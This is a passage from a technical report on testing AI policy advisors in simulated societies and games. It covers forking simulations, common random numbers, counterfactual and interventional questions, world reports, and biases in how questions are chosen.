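*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets and Duéñez-Guzmán, 2023) introduced Concordia, a software library for building such societies. Each agent combines a language model with a memory, and describes in ordinary language what it will attempt. A separate agent then decides what happens as a result. It is called the Game Master, after the referee in games like Dungeons and Dragons. According to *Doing Things with Words* (2025), the Game Master also tells the agents what they observe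 and advances the clock. To keep the story consistent, it can track quantities such as each agent's money. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) explains that the Game Master could then stop an agent from spending more than it has. Researchers can impose more structure by dividing a simulation into scenes with a fixed place, cast and set of events. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses such scenes to recreate the conditions of a laboratory experiment.

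In Concordia, an evaluator can test almost any policy that can be described in words, including an apology or a rumour. But a language model also decides much of the policy's effect. If the Game Master's model reflects the common belief that rent controls cause housing shortages, rent controls will probably cause shortages in its world. Advisors' scores would then measure their agreement with conventional opinion. Paying forecasters to match each other has the same weakness.

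SocioVerse2 keeps more of the world in ordinary code. It records every agent's actions. To fork a run at step 5, it replays the recorded actions for the first four steps and calls the language model only from step 5 onward, so both branches have the same past. Zhang and colleagues attribute any later difference between the branches to the policy alone. That seems too strong, because in several of their studies the model's answers are partly random. Two branches with the same policy could also differ, so comparing one treated branch with one untreated branch mixes the policy's effect with chance.

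Many replays would average out the chance differences, but they are expensive. Zhang and colleagues simulated where people live in Chicago, using 19,235 agents to represent about 2.7 million residents. Similar households in the same area shared one request to the language model, but a run of 15 steps still took about 275,000 requests, in which the model read about 350 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote about 20 million. At assumed prices of 25 cents per million tokens read and $1 per million written, one run would cost about $108, and 1,000 replays with a policy and 1,000 without it would cost about $215,000. Forking late would cost less, because repeating the steps before the fork costs nothing.

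Using language models only for the most influential people takes less computation than using them for everyone. Zhang and colleagues describe simulations of social media in which language models controlled 300 influential users and simple rules controlled the other 700. For the MeToo movement, the correlation between simulated and real changes in opinion was 0.72, compared with 0.48 for the best simulation that used only rules. The running time depended mainly on the number of influential users, so adding ordinary users barely increased it.

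The results can also depend on which language model plays the people. Ferencz and colleagues had four models play the agents in a Starsim epidemic. Each day, every agent either quarantined for 5 points or went out for 10 or 15 points and risked infection. Agents who died lost all their points. When the researchers put the same agent in the same situation repeatedly, Llama 3 70B nearly always made the same choice. Nemotron 120B had a consistency score of about 0.6, where 0.5 means choosing at random. Llama's agents also stayed in quarantine longer and had the fewest infections. The researchers ran each model's epidemic only once, so some of the difference between epidemics may be due to chance.

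Zhang and colleagues found much smaller differences when they replaced the rules in ten classic simulations with language models. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the original simulation's average results, three models scored between 0.885 and 0.900, while fresh runs of the original rules scored 0.911. But the language models may have read about these simulations' famous results. Policy questions rarely have famous results, so the disagreement in the epidemic is probably a better guide to how language models would handle them.

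Another problem arises if the same language model plays the citizens and advises the minister. The advisor can then predict whether citizens will obey a quarantine order by working out what it would do in their place, so it could score very well even if it couldn't predict what real people would do. An evaluator can check for this by running the same society with several models. If each advisor does best in the society that its own model plays, the scores partly measure how closely the advisor resembles the simulated citizens.

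### How far a model stands for its real counterpart

A simulator's realism matters once someone wants to use an advisor's score, or the simulator itself, as evidence about a real country.

Modellers usually begin with *calibration*, adjusting a model's uncertain numbers until its output matches real data. Ferencz and colleagues, for example, chose the distribution of contacts in their model to match Bluetooth records from students' phones at a university in Baghdad. Calibration is necessary, but it doesn't test the model, because the model was adjusted to fit those data.

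Two other studies by Zhang and colleagues show the difference. In one, 600 simulated consumers bought cars in Germany, and the brands' monthly market shares were within 0.44 percentage points of the real ones on average. But the researchers had used the real shares to correct the simulated ones, and they say the match is not evidence of an ability to forecast. In the other, 300 simulated firms answered a monthly business survey, and the researchers compared the resulting index with the real one for 32 months after the language model's training data ended. The average error was 0.892 points, almost the same as the 0.894 from assuming that the index would not change from the month before. The simulated firms were somewhat better than market forecasts at predicting whether the index would rise or fall (59% correct, compared with 52%).

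A model can pass a test on new data and still be wrong about a policy. *Equifinality* means that different mechanisms lead to the same result, so the data can't show which mechanism is real. Imagine a town where each case of a disease infects two other people the following week. In one model, 1.5 of those infections happen at school and 0.5 at home. In another, 0.5 happen at school and 1.5 at home. The town closes its schools after week 4, and each model predicts the number of new cases:

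| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread mainly at school | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| Spread mainly at home | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,800 |

Both models fit the first four weeks perfectly, but one predicts that closing the schools would end the outbreak and the other predicts that cases would keep rising. More data from weeks with open schools would not help the modeller choose between them. The modeller needs a different kind of data, such as where patients think they caught the disease.

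The Chicago study measured segregation as the share of Black or white residents who would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same mix of the two groups. The real figure in 2010 was 83.5%. Zhang and colleagues moved 15% of households at random, which lowered it to about 72%, and then let the simulated households choose where to live. The figure rose to 78.2% when language models made the decisions, and to 78.8% under a simple rule from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which households look only at the race of their neighbours. On this measure, the two models are almost equally good. But if the city improved the schools in one neighbourhood, Schelling's households would not react, whereas the language models' households consider schools, safety and transport and might well move there. Zhang and colleagues could tell the two models apart better by also measuring the segregation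 of Hispanic and Asian residents. This is why a model should have to match several patterns at once.

A study of medicine purchasing shows how much can depend on the choice of simulated world. In one version, the government, companies and hospitals all learned strategies, while in another only the companies did. The two versions were almost equally good at picking the companies that had actually won contracts, with accuracy scores of 0.790 and 0.784 out of 1. But the estimated typical benefit to society was 291 million yuan per market in the first version and 229 million in the second.

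Even the right mechanism can stop working when a policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour in response to it (the *Lucas critique*). For example, suppose people in a frightened city have cut their daily contacts from ten to six, and the government introduces a vaccine that halves the risk of infection per contact. A model that keeps contacts at six predicts that infections will initially fall by 50%. If people feel safe and go back to ten contacts, infections will initially fall by only 17%, because the risk per person drops from 6 units (6 × 1) to 5 (10 × 0.5).

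In the Starsim worlds of Lee and colleagues, people have about six contacts a day whatever happens, so an advisor who correctly expects people to relax after a vaccination campaign would lose marks. Agents that make decisions can help. When Ferencz and colleagues changed how their agents earned points, the agents stayed in quarantine longer, and the peak share of people infected fell from about 50% to 30%.

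But agents that react don't necessarily react as people do. In a trial of the same quarantine game with real students, how much the cost of quarantine mattered depended on how strongly the students believed in the health risks. The language models did not reproduce that pattern. Ferencz and colleagues also told agents that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom, but the choice of country made no detectable difference, and between 95% and 98% of agents caught the disease in all four cases. The prompts included nothing about local attitudes, so richer descriptions might work better, but an evaluator can't make a simulated society represent a particular country just by naming it.

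### How real policy projections have done

Epidemic modellers have compared some of their policy projections with what happened. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked teams of modellers to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under stated assumptions, such as how many people would be vaccinated. It published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios and covered the following 12 to 52 weeks.

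A projection of this kind can fail because its assumptions don't come true or because the model is wrong about what follows from them. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, examined these two causes separately. New variants invalidated the assumptions in half of the rounds of projections. On average, an unexpected variant became dominant 22 weeks after the start of the projections. The Omicron variant made one round obsolete before the hub could publish it.

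The researchers then looked only at weeks when a scenario was still close to reality. Each team had given ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time, but a typical model's ranges did so only about 40% of the time. When the hub combined the teams' projections in a way that preserved their disagreements, the figure rose to 79% for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths. The combined projection was also the best or second best in 29 of 42 comparisons. Individual models were therefore far too confident even when their assumptions held, and combining them removed much of the overconfidence but not all.

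More recent projections also had mixed results. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) reported projections ranging from 31% fewer hospital admissions than the year before to 55% more, depending on vaccination and new variants. The projections captured the combined winter peak of the three diseases but did not predict that COVID-19 would come in several waves.

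None of this tests estimates of what a policy changed, which matter most for policy advice. In three of the hub's rounds, the scenarios assumed different government restrictions, and Howerton and colleagues could not assess how well those assumptions matched reality. Even if the match had been good, it would have allowed a test only of projections under the restrictions that governments chose. The evidence supports using several models together to project the course of an epidemic, but it is much weaker support for any model's estimate of a policy's effect.

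### Which world to use

A game is the best choice for testing general causal skill, meaning the ability to work out causes and effects in an unfamiliar situation. The evaluator should change the rules, generate new maps and use at least two unrelated games, so that knowing one game's manual is not enough. Unrealistic rules matter little, because the test is whether the advisor can learn them from the evidence. Freeciv is the stronger candidate because it has rival actors and real policy choices. Micropolis takes few resources to run and can serve as the second world.

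To test skill in one policy field, the evaluator should use agent-based models of that field in which people change their behaviour when policies change. Building several worlds with different mechanisms is better than perfecting one. In the school example, the disease could spread mainly at school in half of the worlds and mainly at home in the other half, with clues in the history that the advisor reads. An advisor who always recommends closing schools would then score worse than one who first works out how the disease is spreading.

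To judge a specific recommendation, such as closing a particular city's schools next week, the evaluator should run it in several models that fit the city's data but differ in mechanism, rather than rely on the advisor's general score. If closing the schools works in all of them, the case for it is fairly strong. If it works only in models where the disease spreads at school, the city should find out where children are catching it before deciding. The modellers can also use a society of language models to find reactions they overlooked, such as parents sending children to stay with their grandparents. They can then add those reactions to the models that need less compute and check whether closing the schools still works.

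## Forking the world and computing the true answer

Comparing replays of a simulated world with and without a policy is simple in principle, but a mistake in copying the world or handling its random numbers can produce a wrong answer that looks normal.

### From snapshot to answer

Lee and colleagues computed the effects of vaccination in their Starsim epidemics in five steps:

1. Run the world to the snapshot. They ran each epidemic to day 20 under 300 seeds and chose the run whose total infections were closest to the median, which gives the advisor a typical epidemic to read about.
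2. Save everything that can affect the future. In Starsim, this includes who is in contact with whom, who is infected, and when each infected person will recover, because the program has already drawn that date. An evaluator should also save the state of the random-number generator, since nobody can continue the original run exactly without it.
3. Copy the saved world and change the policy in the copies. Lee and colleagues made four arms: no vaccine, and a vaccine for 25%, 50% or 90% of people on day 21.
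4. Run every arm forward under the same list of new seeds. With 1,000 seeds, four arms and four epidemics, this took 16,000 runs.
5. Compare the outcomes between arms.

These are the median numbers of new infections between day 20 and day 60 in two of the four epidemics:

| | No vaccine | 25% vaccinated | 50% vaccinated | 90% vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest epidemic | 2,824 | 1,383 | 494 | 55 |
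| Fastest epidemic | 866 | 656 | 450 | 139 |

Vaccinating half the population lowers the median by 2,330 infections in the slowest epidemic but by only 416 in the fastest. The program picks recipients at random, and most people in the fastest epidemic have already been infected, so about four in five doses there go to people who gain nothing from them. An advisor who says that this policy will halve new infections is nearly right about the fastest epidemic, but the true reduction in the slowest is 83%.

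How to save a world depends on the program. For Micropolis, Lee and colleagues copied the program's entire memory at the snapshot and restored it before every replay. This captures everything, including details that a saved game might leave out. For Freeciv, they used the game's own save files. In SocioVerse2, Zhang and colleagues instead replay the recorded actions, which also restores each agent's memory of what it recently did. Replaying works only if the recorded actions fully determine how the world changes.

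### How many replays to run

We learn very little about a change's effect from one run with it and one without it. In the earlier version of their test, Lee and colleagues ran each altered Freeciv game forward only once. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 whether or not a civilization becomes a republic. In half of all pairs of independent runs, the event will still happen in one run but not the other, and the change will seem to have caused or prevented it.

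If an event has probability p, its share of n replays has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far the share typically falls from p. With p = 0.5 and 1,000 replays, the standard error is 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. A policy's effect is the difference between two such shares. If the two sets of replays are independent and each share has a standard error of 0.016, the standard error of the difference is √(0.016² + 0.016²), or about 0.022.

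Using the same random events in both arms can reduce this error. If an unlucky replay in one arm is also unlucky in the other, much of the bad luck cancels when we subtract. Modellers call this technique *common random numbers*. Klein and colleagues give the formula behind it, where X and Y are the outcomes in the two arms:

var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y)

The more closely the outcomes move together, the larger the covariance, and the smaller the error of the difference. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error with 1,000 replays falls from 0.022 to 0.010. Here are the standard errors in percentage points, for an event with a probability of 0.5 in both arms:

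| Replays per arm | One arm | Difference, independent arms | Difference, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the arms have a correlation of 0.8, 1,000 replays of each give the same precision as 5,000 replays of each with independent arms. To estimate an effect to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 3,840 replays per arm at that correlation, compared with about 19,200 if the arms are independent.

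However, a correlation of 0.8 is often impossible because an effective policy makes the arms differ. In the epidemic example, the hospitals overflow in 300 of 1,000 replays with the schools open and in 120 of 1,000 with the schools closed. The correlation is highest, at only 0.56, if every seed that causes an overflow with the schools closed also causes one with the schools open. The standard error of the 18-point effect then falls from 1.8 points to 1.2, which is a useful gain but smaller than the table suggests.

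Estimating the probability of a rare event takes more replays. Lee and colleagues note that an event that never happens in 1,000 replays could still have a probability as high as 0.003. Suppose a policy halves the risk of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. With 1,000 independent replays per arm, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 percentage points, so the evaluator could easily miss the effect or get its direction wrong.

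Natural conditionals also require many replays, because only those in which the condition holds count. If a war breaks out in 100 of 1,000 replays, an evaluator estimating how often some outcome follows a war can use only those 100, which gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues required at least 100 such replays for their Freeciv questions.

### Why sharing a seed is not enough

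If a simulator takes all its random numbers from one list, giving both arms the same seed matches their random events only until one arm uses a number that the other doesn't.

Suppose Ann and Ben, who never meet, are each exposed to a disease with a 30% risk of infection. In one arm, Ann has had a vaccine that cuts her risk to 1.5%. A person becomes infected if the next number on the list is below their risk. Both arms use the same list:

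| Next number | Ann unvaccinated | Ann vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Ann is infected | Ann is not infected |
| 0.20 | Sets the length of Ann's illness | Ben is infected |
| 0.64 | Ben is not infected | Sets the length of Ben's illness |

Ben was infected because he received the random number that would have set the length of Ann's illness, so her vaccine only appears to have given him the disease. Such accidents average out over many replays, so the estimated effect is still correct. But the arms are almost independent, so sharing the seed helps the evaluator very little.

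The remedy is to tie each random number to a particular decision, person and moment. Klein and colleagues built this into Starsim in several parts:

- Each kind of decision, such as whether someone is infected or how long an illness lasts, has its own stream of random numbers. The program computes the stream's starting point from the seed and the decision's name, so it is the same in both arms.
- At every time step, the program returns each stream to its start and jumps ahead by a fixed amount for each step so far. The numbers used on day 30 therefore don't depend on how many the program used on day 29.
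- Each person has a numbered slot and always takes the number in that position. If only the people in slots 0, 5 and 21 need a number, the program draws 22 numbers and throws away 19.
- When one person might infect another, the program combines a number from each of them by a fixed formula. Adding or removing a third person doesn't change the result for that pair.

Births are harder to handle because the policy may change how many there are. Starsim draws each baby's slot at random from a large range, using a random number that belongs to a parent. If each baby took the next free slot instead, one extra birth would move every later baby to a different slot. With random slots, two babies occasionally get the same one and then share some of their random numbers for life. A larger range makes this rarer, but the program has to draw more numbers.

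Contacts need similar care because, in many models, one additional person looking for a partner can change everyone else's partner. Starsim has methods that keep the effect local, but the most detailed one becomes very slow in large populations.

The benefit depends heavily on the policy. Klein and colleagues compared Starsim with and without this system, using matching seeds in both cases. For a package of care that prevents deaths from bleeding after childbirth, the system cut the number of replays needed for a given precision 38-fold when 10% of mothers received the package, but only threefold when 90% did. For a vaccine, the reduction was more than tenfold at 5% coverage and about 20% at 90% coverage.

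The benefit of matching random numbers also shrinks over time. In a model of male circumcision to prevent HIV, the system reduced the number of replays needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24 after five years, but only 1.4 after 50. Matching the random numbers removes only the differences that the policy did not cause, and a large policy, or a small one whose effects have spread for decades, changes so many lives that the two arms really do diverge. Common random numbers are therefore most useful for small, recent changes, which are also the hardest to measure without them.

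An evaluator may not be able to use the technique. Modellers have to rebuild an existing simulator to add it, and one careless call to an ordinary random-number function can break the match between arms. In a society of language-model agents, the evaluator usually can't control the random draws of a model that runs on another company's computers. Independent arms will still give the right average there, but they need more replays.

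### What would have happened in this particular run

Averaging over many new seeds estimates how closing the schools at this snapshot would change the chance of an overflow, which is an interventional question. The average doesn't show whether closing them would have prevented the overflow in one particular run, which is a unit-level question. To answer that, the evaluator has to return to the snapshot, restore that run's random draws, close the schools and run the world forward again.

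The two answers can differ widely. In the hospital example, suppose the evaluator has matched the arms properly, and all 120 overflows with the schools closed happen under seeds that also cause an overflow with the schools open. Closing the schools would then have prevented 180 of the 300 overflows, or 60%. But if we ignore what happened and replay the closed arm with new seeds, 88% of runs avoid an overflow. The 60% figure is lower because the overflow is evidence that the run had bad luck, perhaps an early outbreak in a care home, much of which would have remained with the schools closed. An evaluator who used 88% as the answer would penalise an advisor who correctly said 60%.

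Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, measured how much accuracy a counterfactual prediction loses by ignoring what happened in the original run. A language model configured a simulated 5G base station according to an operator's written request, and they asked how the network would have performed if the request had been different. To get the true answer, they reran the simulation with the new request and the same seed. A fresh run with the new request had an average error of 0.28 for data speed and 0.52 for delay. They then inferred the hidden random conditions from the original run and replayed them in a simpler model of the network. The errors fell to 0.15 and 0.35, even though the simpler model was less realistic. This is good evidence that the history of a run contains useful information about its counterfactuals. However, the true answers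 depend on a shared seed, so they are only as good as the simulator's matching of random draws between runs.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CG-World*, set four conditions for calling a branch a strict counterfactual. Their dataset contains short scenes from computer graphics, including 10,000 such branches in which, for example, someone grips a container differently or the container is more slippery. Applied to a policy, the conditions are:

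- The branch starts from a history that actually happened in the simulator and that the evaluator recorded in full.
- Everything outside the policy's influence stays the same, including the random draws.
- The simulator actually carries out the alternative policy.
- The evaluator records the effect on that individual history, as well as any average.

A thousand fresh replays of a school closure fail these conditions, even if their average is accurate, because they don't keep the random draws of any completed history. Cai and colleagues also distinguish changing an action from changing a mechanism. Closing schools is an action, whereas making the virus less infectious changes a mechanism. A simulator can do both equally easily, but a minister can't order the virus to be less infectious.

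### When the same probabilities give different counterfactuals

Keeping the random draws fixed sounds precise, but it depends on how the program turns a random number into an event. Let a single random number between 0 and 1 decide whether the hospitals overflow. The program could use it in several ways that all give a 30% chance with the schools open and a 12% chance with them closed:

| Rule in the program | Overflows that closing the schools would have prevented |
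|---|---|
| Overflow if the number is below 0.30 (open) or below 0.12 (closed) | 60% |
| A separate, unrelated number for each arm | 88% |
| Overflow if the number is below 0.30 (open) or above 0.88 (closed) | 100% |

Under the last rule, closing the schools prevents every overflow that would have happened, but causes new ones in about 17% (0.12/0.70) of the runs that would otherwise have had none. The evaluator can't learn which rule the program uses from fresh replays, however many they run, because every rule gives the same chance of an overflow in each arm. They can find out by reading the code, but the programmer may have chosen the rule for convenience, without thinking about counterfactuals.

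The choice is less obvious with more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a simulated mayor has a 50% chance of closing schools, a 30% chance of requiring masks and a 20% chance of waiting, and happens to choose masks. A more alarming hospital report would have changed the chances to 70%, 20% and 10%. What would this mayor have done after reading that report?

A common convention is *Gumbel-max sampling*, in which the program scores each option by adding a random number to the logarithm of the option's probability. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a long right tail. The program picks the option with the highest score, and this method selects each option with exactly its assigned probability. For a counterfactual, the program keeps the same random numbers, changes the probabilities and picks the highest score again. *Counterfactual Off-Policy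 Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) is an early paper on this approach.

With this method, a mayor who chose masks would still choose them about 65% of the time after the more alarming report, even though the mayor would choose them in only 20% of fresh runs. The mayor could switch to closing schools, which has become more likely, but not to waiting, whose probability has fallen by a larger factor than that of masks. This seems reasonable, since an alarming report should not persuade anyone to wait.

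But other methods are equally consistent with the probabilities. A program could divide the range from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one option's probability, then draw a random number and pick the option whose segment contains it. If the segments are in the order schools, masks, waiting, the mayor sticks with masks 33% of the time. If masks come first, the figure is 67%, so the correct answer to a question about the mayor would depend on the order in which the code lists the options.

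Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give a reason to distrust Gumbel-max sampling when a language model makes the decisions. The method always favours the word that the model produced, even if that word would mean something else in the new situation. In their example, an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Had it met a lion, option 2 would have been to face the animal. Keeping the random numbers makes option 2 more likely, so a cautious agent becomes a brave one. Pona and colleagues instead infer whether the original choice was cautious or brave, and carry that over to the lion. They prove that their method also gives the right probabilities on average, so no experiment on the agent can show which method is correct.

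This limits what an evaluator should ask. In the hospital example, any rule that gives chances of 30% and 12% puts the share of overflows prevented between 60% and 100%. An advisor who says that closing the schools would probably have prevented the overflow is therefore right under every rule. Whether 65% is a better answer than 95% depends on the programmer's choice of rule, so scoring an advisor on that difference would be unfair. The problem is smaller when a random draw represents something fixed about the world, such as whether a patient is naturally resistant, because it is then clear what should stay the same. When it isn't clear, an interventional question is safer.

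### How forking goes wrong

The easiest test is to fork the world without changing anything. The evaluator restores the snapshot and its random-number state, runs the world forward and compares the result with the original run. Every recorded quantity should match at every step. A mismatch means that the saved state is incomplete or that the program gets random numbers from somewhere else, as Micropolis did when it took a new seed from the clock.

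A more serious error is to have no saved state. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues disclose that they originally computed the Starsim answers without one. They ran each epidemic from day 0 under 300 seeds and treated a run as a replay of the chosen one if its total infections on day 20 were within 15% of the chosen run's. For the slowest epidemic, the advisor was told of 431 infections, but the answer was computed from 131 runs with between 367 and 495. Those runs could also differ in how many people were still infectious, which strongly affects how an epidemic continues. The researchers found that only the chosen run matched everything in the advisor's report.

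Replays with different pasts are a sign of this error. Lee and colleagues corrected it by saving the chosen run's full state on day 20, starting the 16,000 new runs from that snapshot, and rescoring the forecasts they had already collected. They also checked that every replay had the same history before the snapshot, that the right people received the vaccine on the right day, and that new infections in each replay never exceeded the number of people still uninfected. They did not correct their yes-or-no questions about which of two regions would have more infections, but excluded them from the main results.

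Another weakness of those uncorrected questions is their sampling error. To estimate the chance that one region would have more infections than another, the researchers compared every run of the first region with every run of the second. For one pair of regions, this gave 20,567 comparisons from only 288 runs. As the researchers acknowledge, the comparisons are not independent, so the sampling error is much larger than it would be for 20,567 independent comparisons.

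The simulator may also undo the policy. Freeciv's built-in players choose their own governments, so a civilization that an evaluator turns into a republic might return to despotism a few turns later. The apparent effect would then be small, even if republics do very well. An evaluator can detect this by recording the government on every turn. If the advisor was asked what would happen if the civilization became a republic, the return to despotism is part of the answer. The evaluator needs to block it only when the question is about remaining a republic.

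An edit can change more than the policy, or leave out part of it. A Freeciv civilization normally goes through a period of anarchy when it changes government, and it needs the right technology to become a republic. Editing the saved game can skip both, so the result may be too favourable to the policy. Adding 500 gold to a treasury to represent a subsidy has a similar problem, because in a real country somebody has to pay for it. Before running anything, the evaluator should compare the two saved worlds field by field and be able to explain every difference. This comparison can also reveal timing errors. An early version of the Starsim code started vaccinating on day 0 instead of day 21, so the arms would have differed before the policy was supposed to begin. Lee and colleagues fixed this before producing their reported results.

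Finally, an evaluator can bias the answer by discarding runs. Lee and colleagues replaced two of 8,000 Freeciv replays because the civilization through which their software observed the game had been eliminated. They estimate that replacing one replay changes a probability by at most 0.001 in most questions, or by 0.01 in a conditional question with only 100 relevant replays. They had also dropped an entire game in which the observing civilization died in 3.1% of replays. In a test of policy advice, discarding such replays could hide a policy's most important effect. If an alliance saves a civilization from destruction in a tenth of replays, and the evaluator discards every replay in which the civilization is destroyed, the remaining replays will not show that benefit. If one arm loses more replays than the other, the comparison may be biased in this way.

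## Writing the questions and the report the advisor reads

A test with a correct answer key is still unfair if the advisor can't work out the answer or misunderstands the question. The evaluator therefore needs questions with only one reasonable reading and a good *world report*, the document that describes the snapshot and its history.

### What goes into a world report

In the earlier version of their test, Lee and colleagues published part of a report on a Freeciv game at turn 60. It begins with a table of the five civilizations. The leading civilization, the Komi, was a despotism with 19 cities, 10 technologies and 261 gold. The report then gives each quantity at five-turn intervals, so the advisor can see that the Komi's gold grew from 50 on turn 1 to 113 on turn 30 and 261 on turn 60. It ends with a log of events, which records, for example, that the Komi finished the Great Wall on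 turn 56 and that the Uyghurs, who had been in anarchy since turn 48, discovered the technology for becoming a republic on turn 58.

The early reports included maps. Those in the newer test don't, but they list which civilizations are at war, at peace or allied. Each contains about 20 kilobytes of text, much less than the 57-page reports people read in IARPA's FOCUS program.

The history matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues gave 24 language models different versions of the reports on their Micropolis cities and asked them to forecast population, traffic, crime and other measures. Without the history table, the average error was about three-quarters larger. Keeping only the last two years of history didn't help, but one row per game year worked as well as one row per month. If space is short, an evaluator should therefore include figures less often before shortening the history.

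A report may also omit information that affects the correct answer. In Freeciv, the true probability depends on the complete saved game, but the reports omit where the cities are and what each civilization is researching. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models' errors may come from this gap. They could rule it out as the main problem in Starsim, where textbook epidemic equations, using only numbers printed in the report, came within 12% of the true median for every question without a vaccine. A similar check is worth looking for in any new world, because without one nobody can tell whether errors come from the advisor or the report.

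### One event, three questions

One of the questions in the earlier test was whether the Komi would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Suppose we want to know how becoming a republic would affect this, and that the game works as follows. War and peace are equally likely. In peacetime, the Komi have a 70% chance of passing 25 cities under any government. In wartime, the chance is 30% for a despotism but only 10% for a republic. The computer player that runs the Komi chooses a republic in 80% of peaceful replays and 20% of the others. The same event then has three different probabilities:

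| Type | Wording | Replays that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Will the Komi have more than 25 cities at turn 240? | All replays | 48% |
| Natural conditional | You learn that the Komi chose to become a republic. Will they have more than 25 cities at turn 240? | Those in which the Komi chose a republic | 58% |
| Interventional | Someone outside the game makes the Komi a republic, whatever they would have chosen. Will they have more than 25 cities at turn 240? | All replays from the altered snapshot | 40% |

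Becoming a republic is bad for the Komi, because they would have a 50% chance if someone kept them a despotism. But the news that they chose a republic is good, because it suggests they are at peace.

Suppose the evaluator just asks, "If the Komi become a republic, will they have more than 25 cities at turn 240?" An advisor who answers 58% and one who answers 40% could both have read the question reasonably. If the answer key has 40%, the first advisor will seem to misunderstand republics when it only read the question differently than the evaluator intended. A language model that treats every "if" as news that the event has happened would make this mistake throughout the test, and its score would not measure how well it understands policy.

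Lee and colleagues worded the two kinds of conditional question differently. For natural conditionals, they first asked the question without a condition, then told the model that one fact about turns 61 to 90 had been revealed, and asked again. For vaccination, they added a line headed "PLANNED INTERVENTION" saying that the region would run a campaign on day 21. This is clear enough in Starsim, where nobody inside the program decides whether to vaccinate. In a world with simulated ministers, an advisor could reasonably take a planned campaign as a sign that the epidemic was getting worse, so the question should state that the decision came from outside the simulation.

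### Pinning down the policy and the outcome

A loosely described policy can have more than one true effect. The Starsim questions stated that 50% of the population would be vaccinated, but not that the program would pick people at random. In the fastest epidemic, random selection meant that most doses went to people who had already been infected, and the median was 450 new infections. If the health workers had skipped those people, they would have had enough doses for all 1,006 people still at risk, and the median would have been below 139, the figure for 90% coverage. Adding "chosen at random" to the question would have kept an advisor from losing marks for assuming that health workers would skip people already infected.

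The start date needs the same care. Lee and colleagues began vaccinating on the day after the snapshot, so the advisor knew the state of the epidemic when the policy started. If the campaign had started on day 40, the advisor would first have had to predict how far the disease would spread by then, and the evaluator couldn't easily have separated errors about the epidemic from errors about the vaccine.

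How far ahead to ask depends on how quickly the policy works. Vaccinating half the population in the slowest epidemic lowered the median by about 1,280 infections by day 40 and 2,330 by day 60, so questions about the two dates test different things. In the fastest epidemic, the reduction was 416 by either date, because the outbreak was practically over by day 40. The day-60 question there repeated the day-40 question, so counting both gave that world's answers double weight.

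The outcome also needs rules for borderline cases. In the Freeciv questions, a tie in population doesn't count as having more people, an event on the final turn counts, and anarchy counts as a form of government. Without the anarchy rule, two careful advisors could disagree about whether a government had changed once or twice.

Even the instructions for formatting an answer can affect it. Lee and colleagues used 0.65 and 0.03 as example values when showing models how to write a list of probabilities. When they asked Micropolis questions one at a time, GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 about a quarter of the time. With two questions per prompt, it did so about 2% of the time. They couldn't establish that the model was copying the example, but using a blank placeholder instead of numbers would rule that out.

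### Foresight and hindsight

In the foresight version of a question, the report stops at the snapshot, leaving the advisor in the position of a minister who has to decide. In the hindsight version, the report continues to the end of the actual run, as it would for a public inquiry. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, a summary of its research program, gives an example of a hindsight judgement in which reviewers of an intelligence failure conclude that the analysts would have avoided it if they had double-checked their assumptions.

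The two versions can have very different answers. In the hospital example, the chance of an overflow with the schools closed is 12% in foresight. With properly matched arms, it rises to 40% once the advisor reads that the schools stayed open and the hospitals overflowed. An evaluator who asks both versions about the same fork can see whether the advisor learns from the ending or ignores it by answering 12% both times.

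Inquiries usually follow disasters, so an evaluator writing hindsight questions may choose only histories that ended badly. An advisor could then score well by always claiming that another policy would have worked better. The test should therefore include histories that ended well, some of which would have ended badly under the alternative policy.

An evaluator can also get the answer key wrong by replaying a disastrous run with new seeds instead of the run's original random draws. Even a policy with no effect will then seem to have had a 70% chance of preventing the overflow, because 70% of replays with the schools open have no overflow anyway.

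### How the choice of questions rewards a constant guess

Choosing questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 can make a thoughtless advisor look good. An evaluator may be tempted to do this in a simulator, where the true probability of every event is known before the question is asked.

Suppose the events in a simulator have an average probability of 20%, and the report contains no clue about which are more likely. The best an advisor can do is to answer 20% every time. Now the evaluator selects questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average squared gap between a constant answer f and the true probability is then

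1/12 + (f − 1/2)²

The advisor who answers 20% scores 0.173, while one who always answers 50% gets a better (lower) score of 0.083. The second advisor knows less about the world, but its answers happen to match the evaluator's method of selection.

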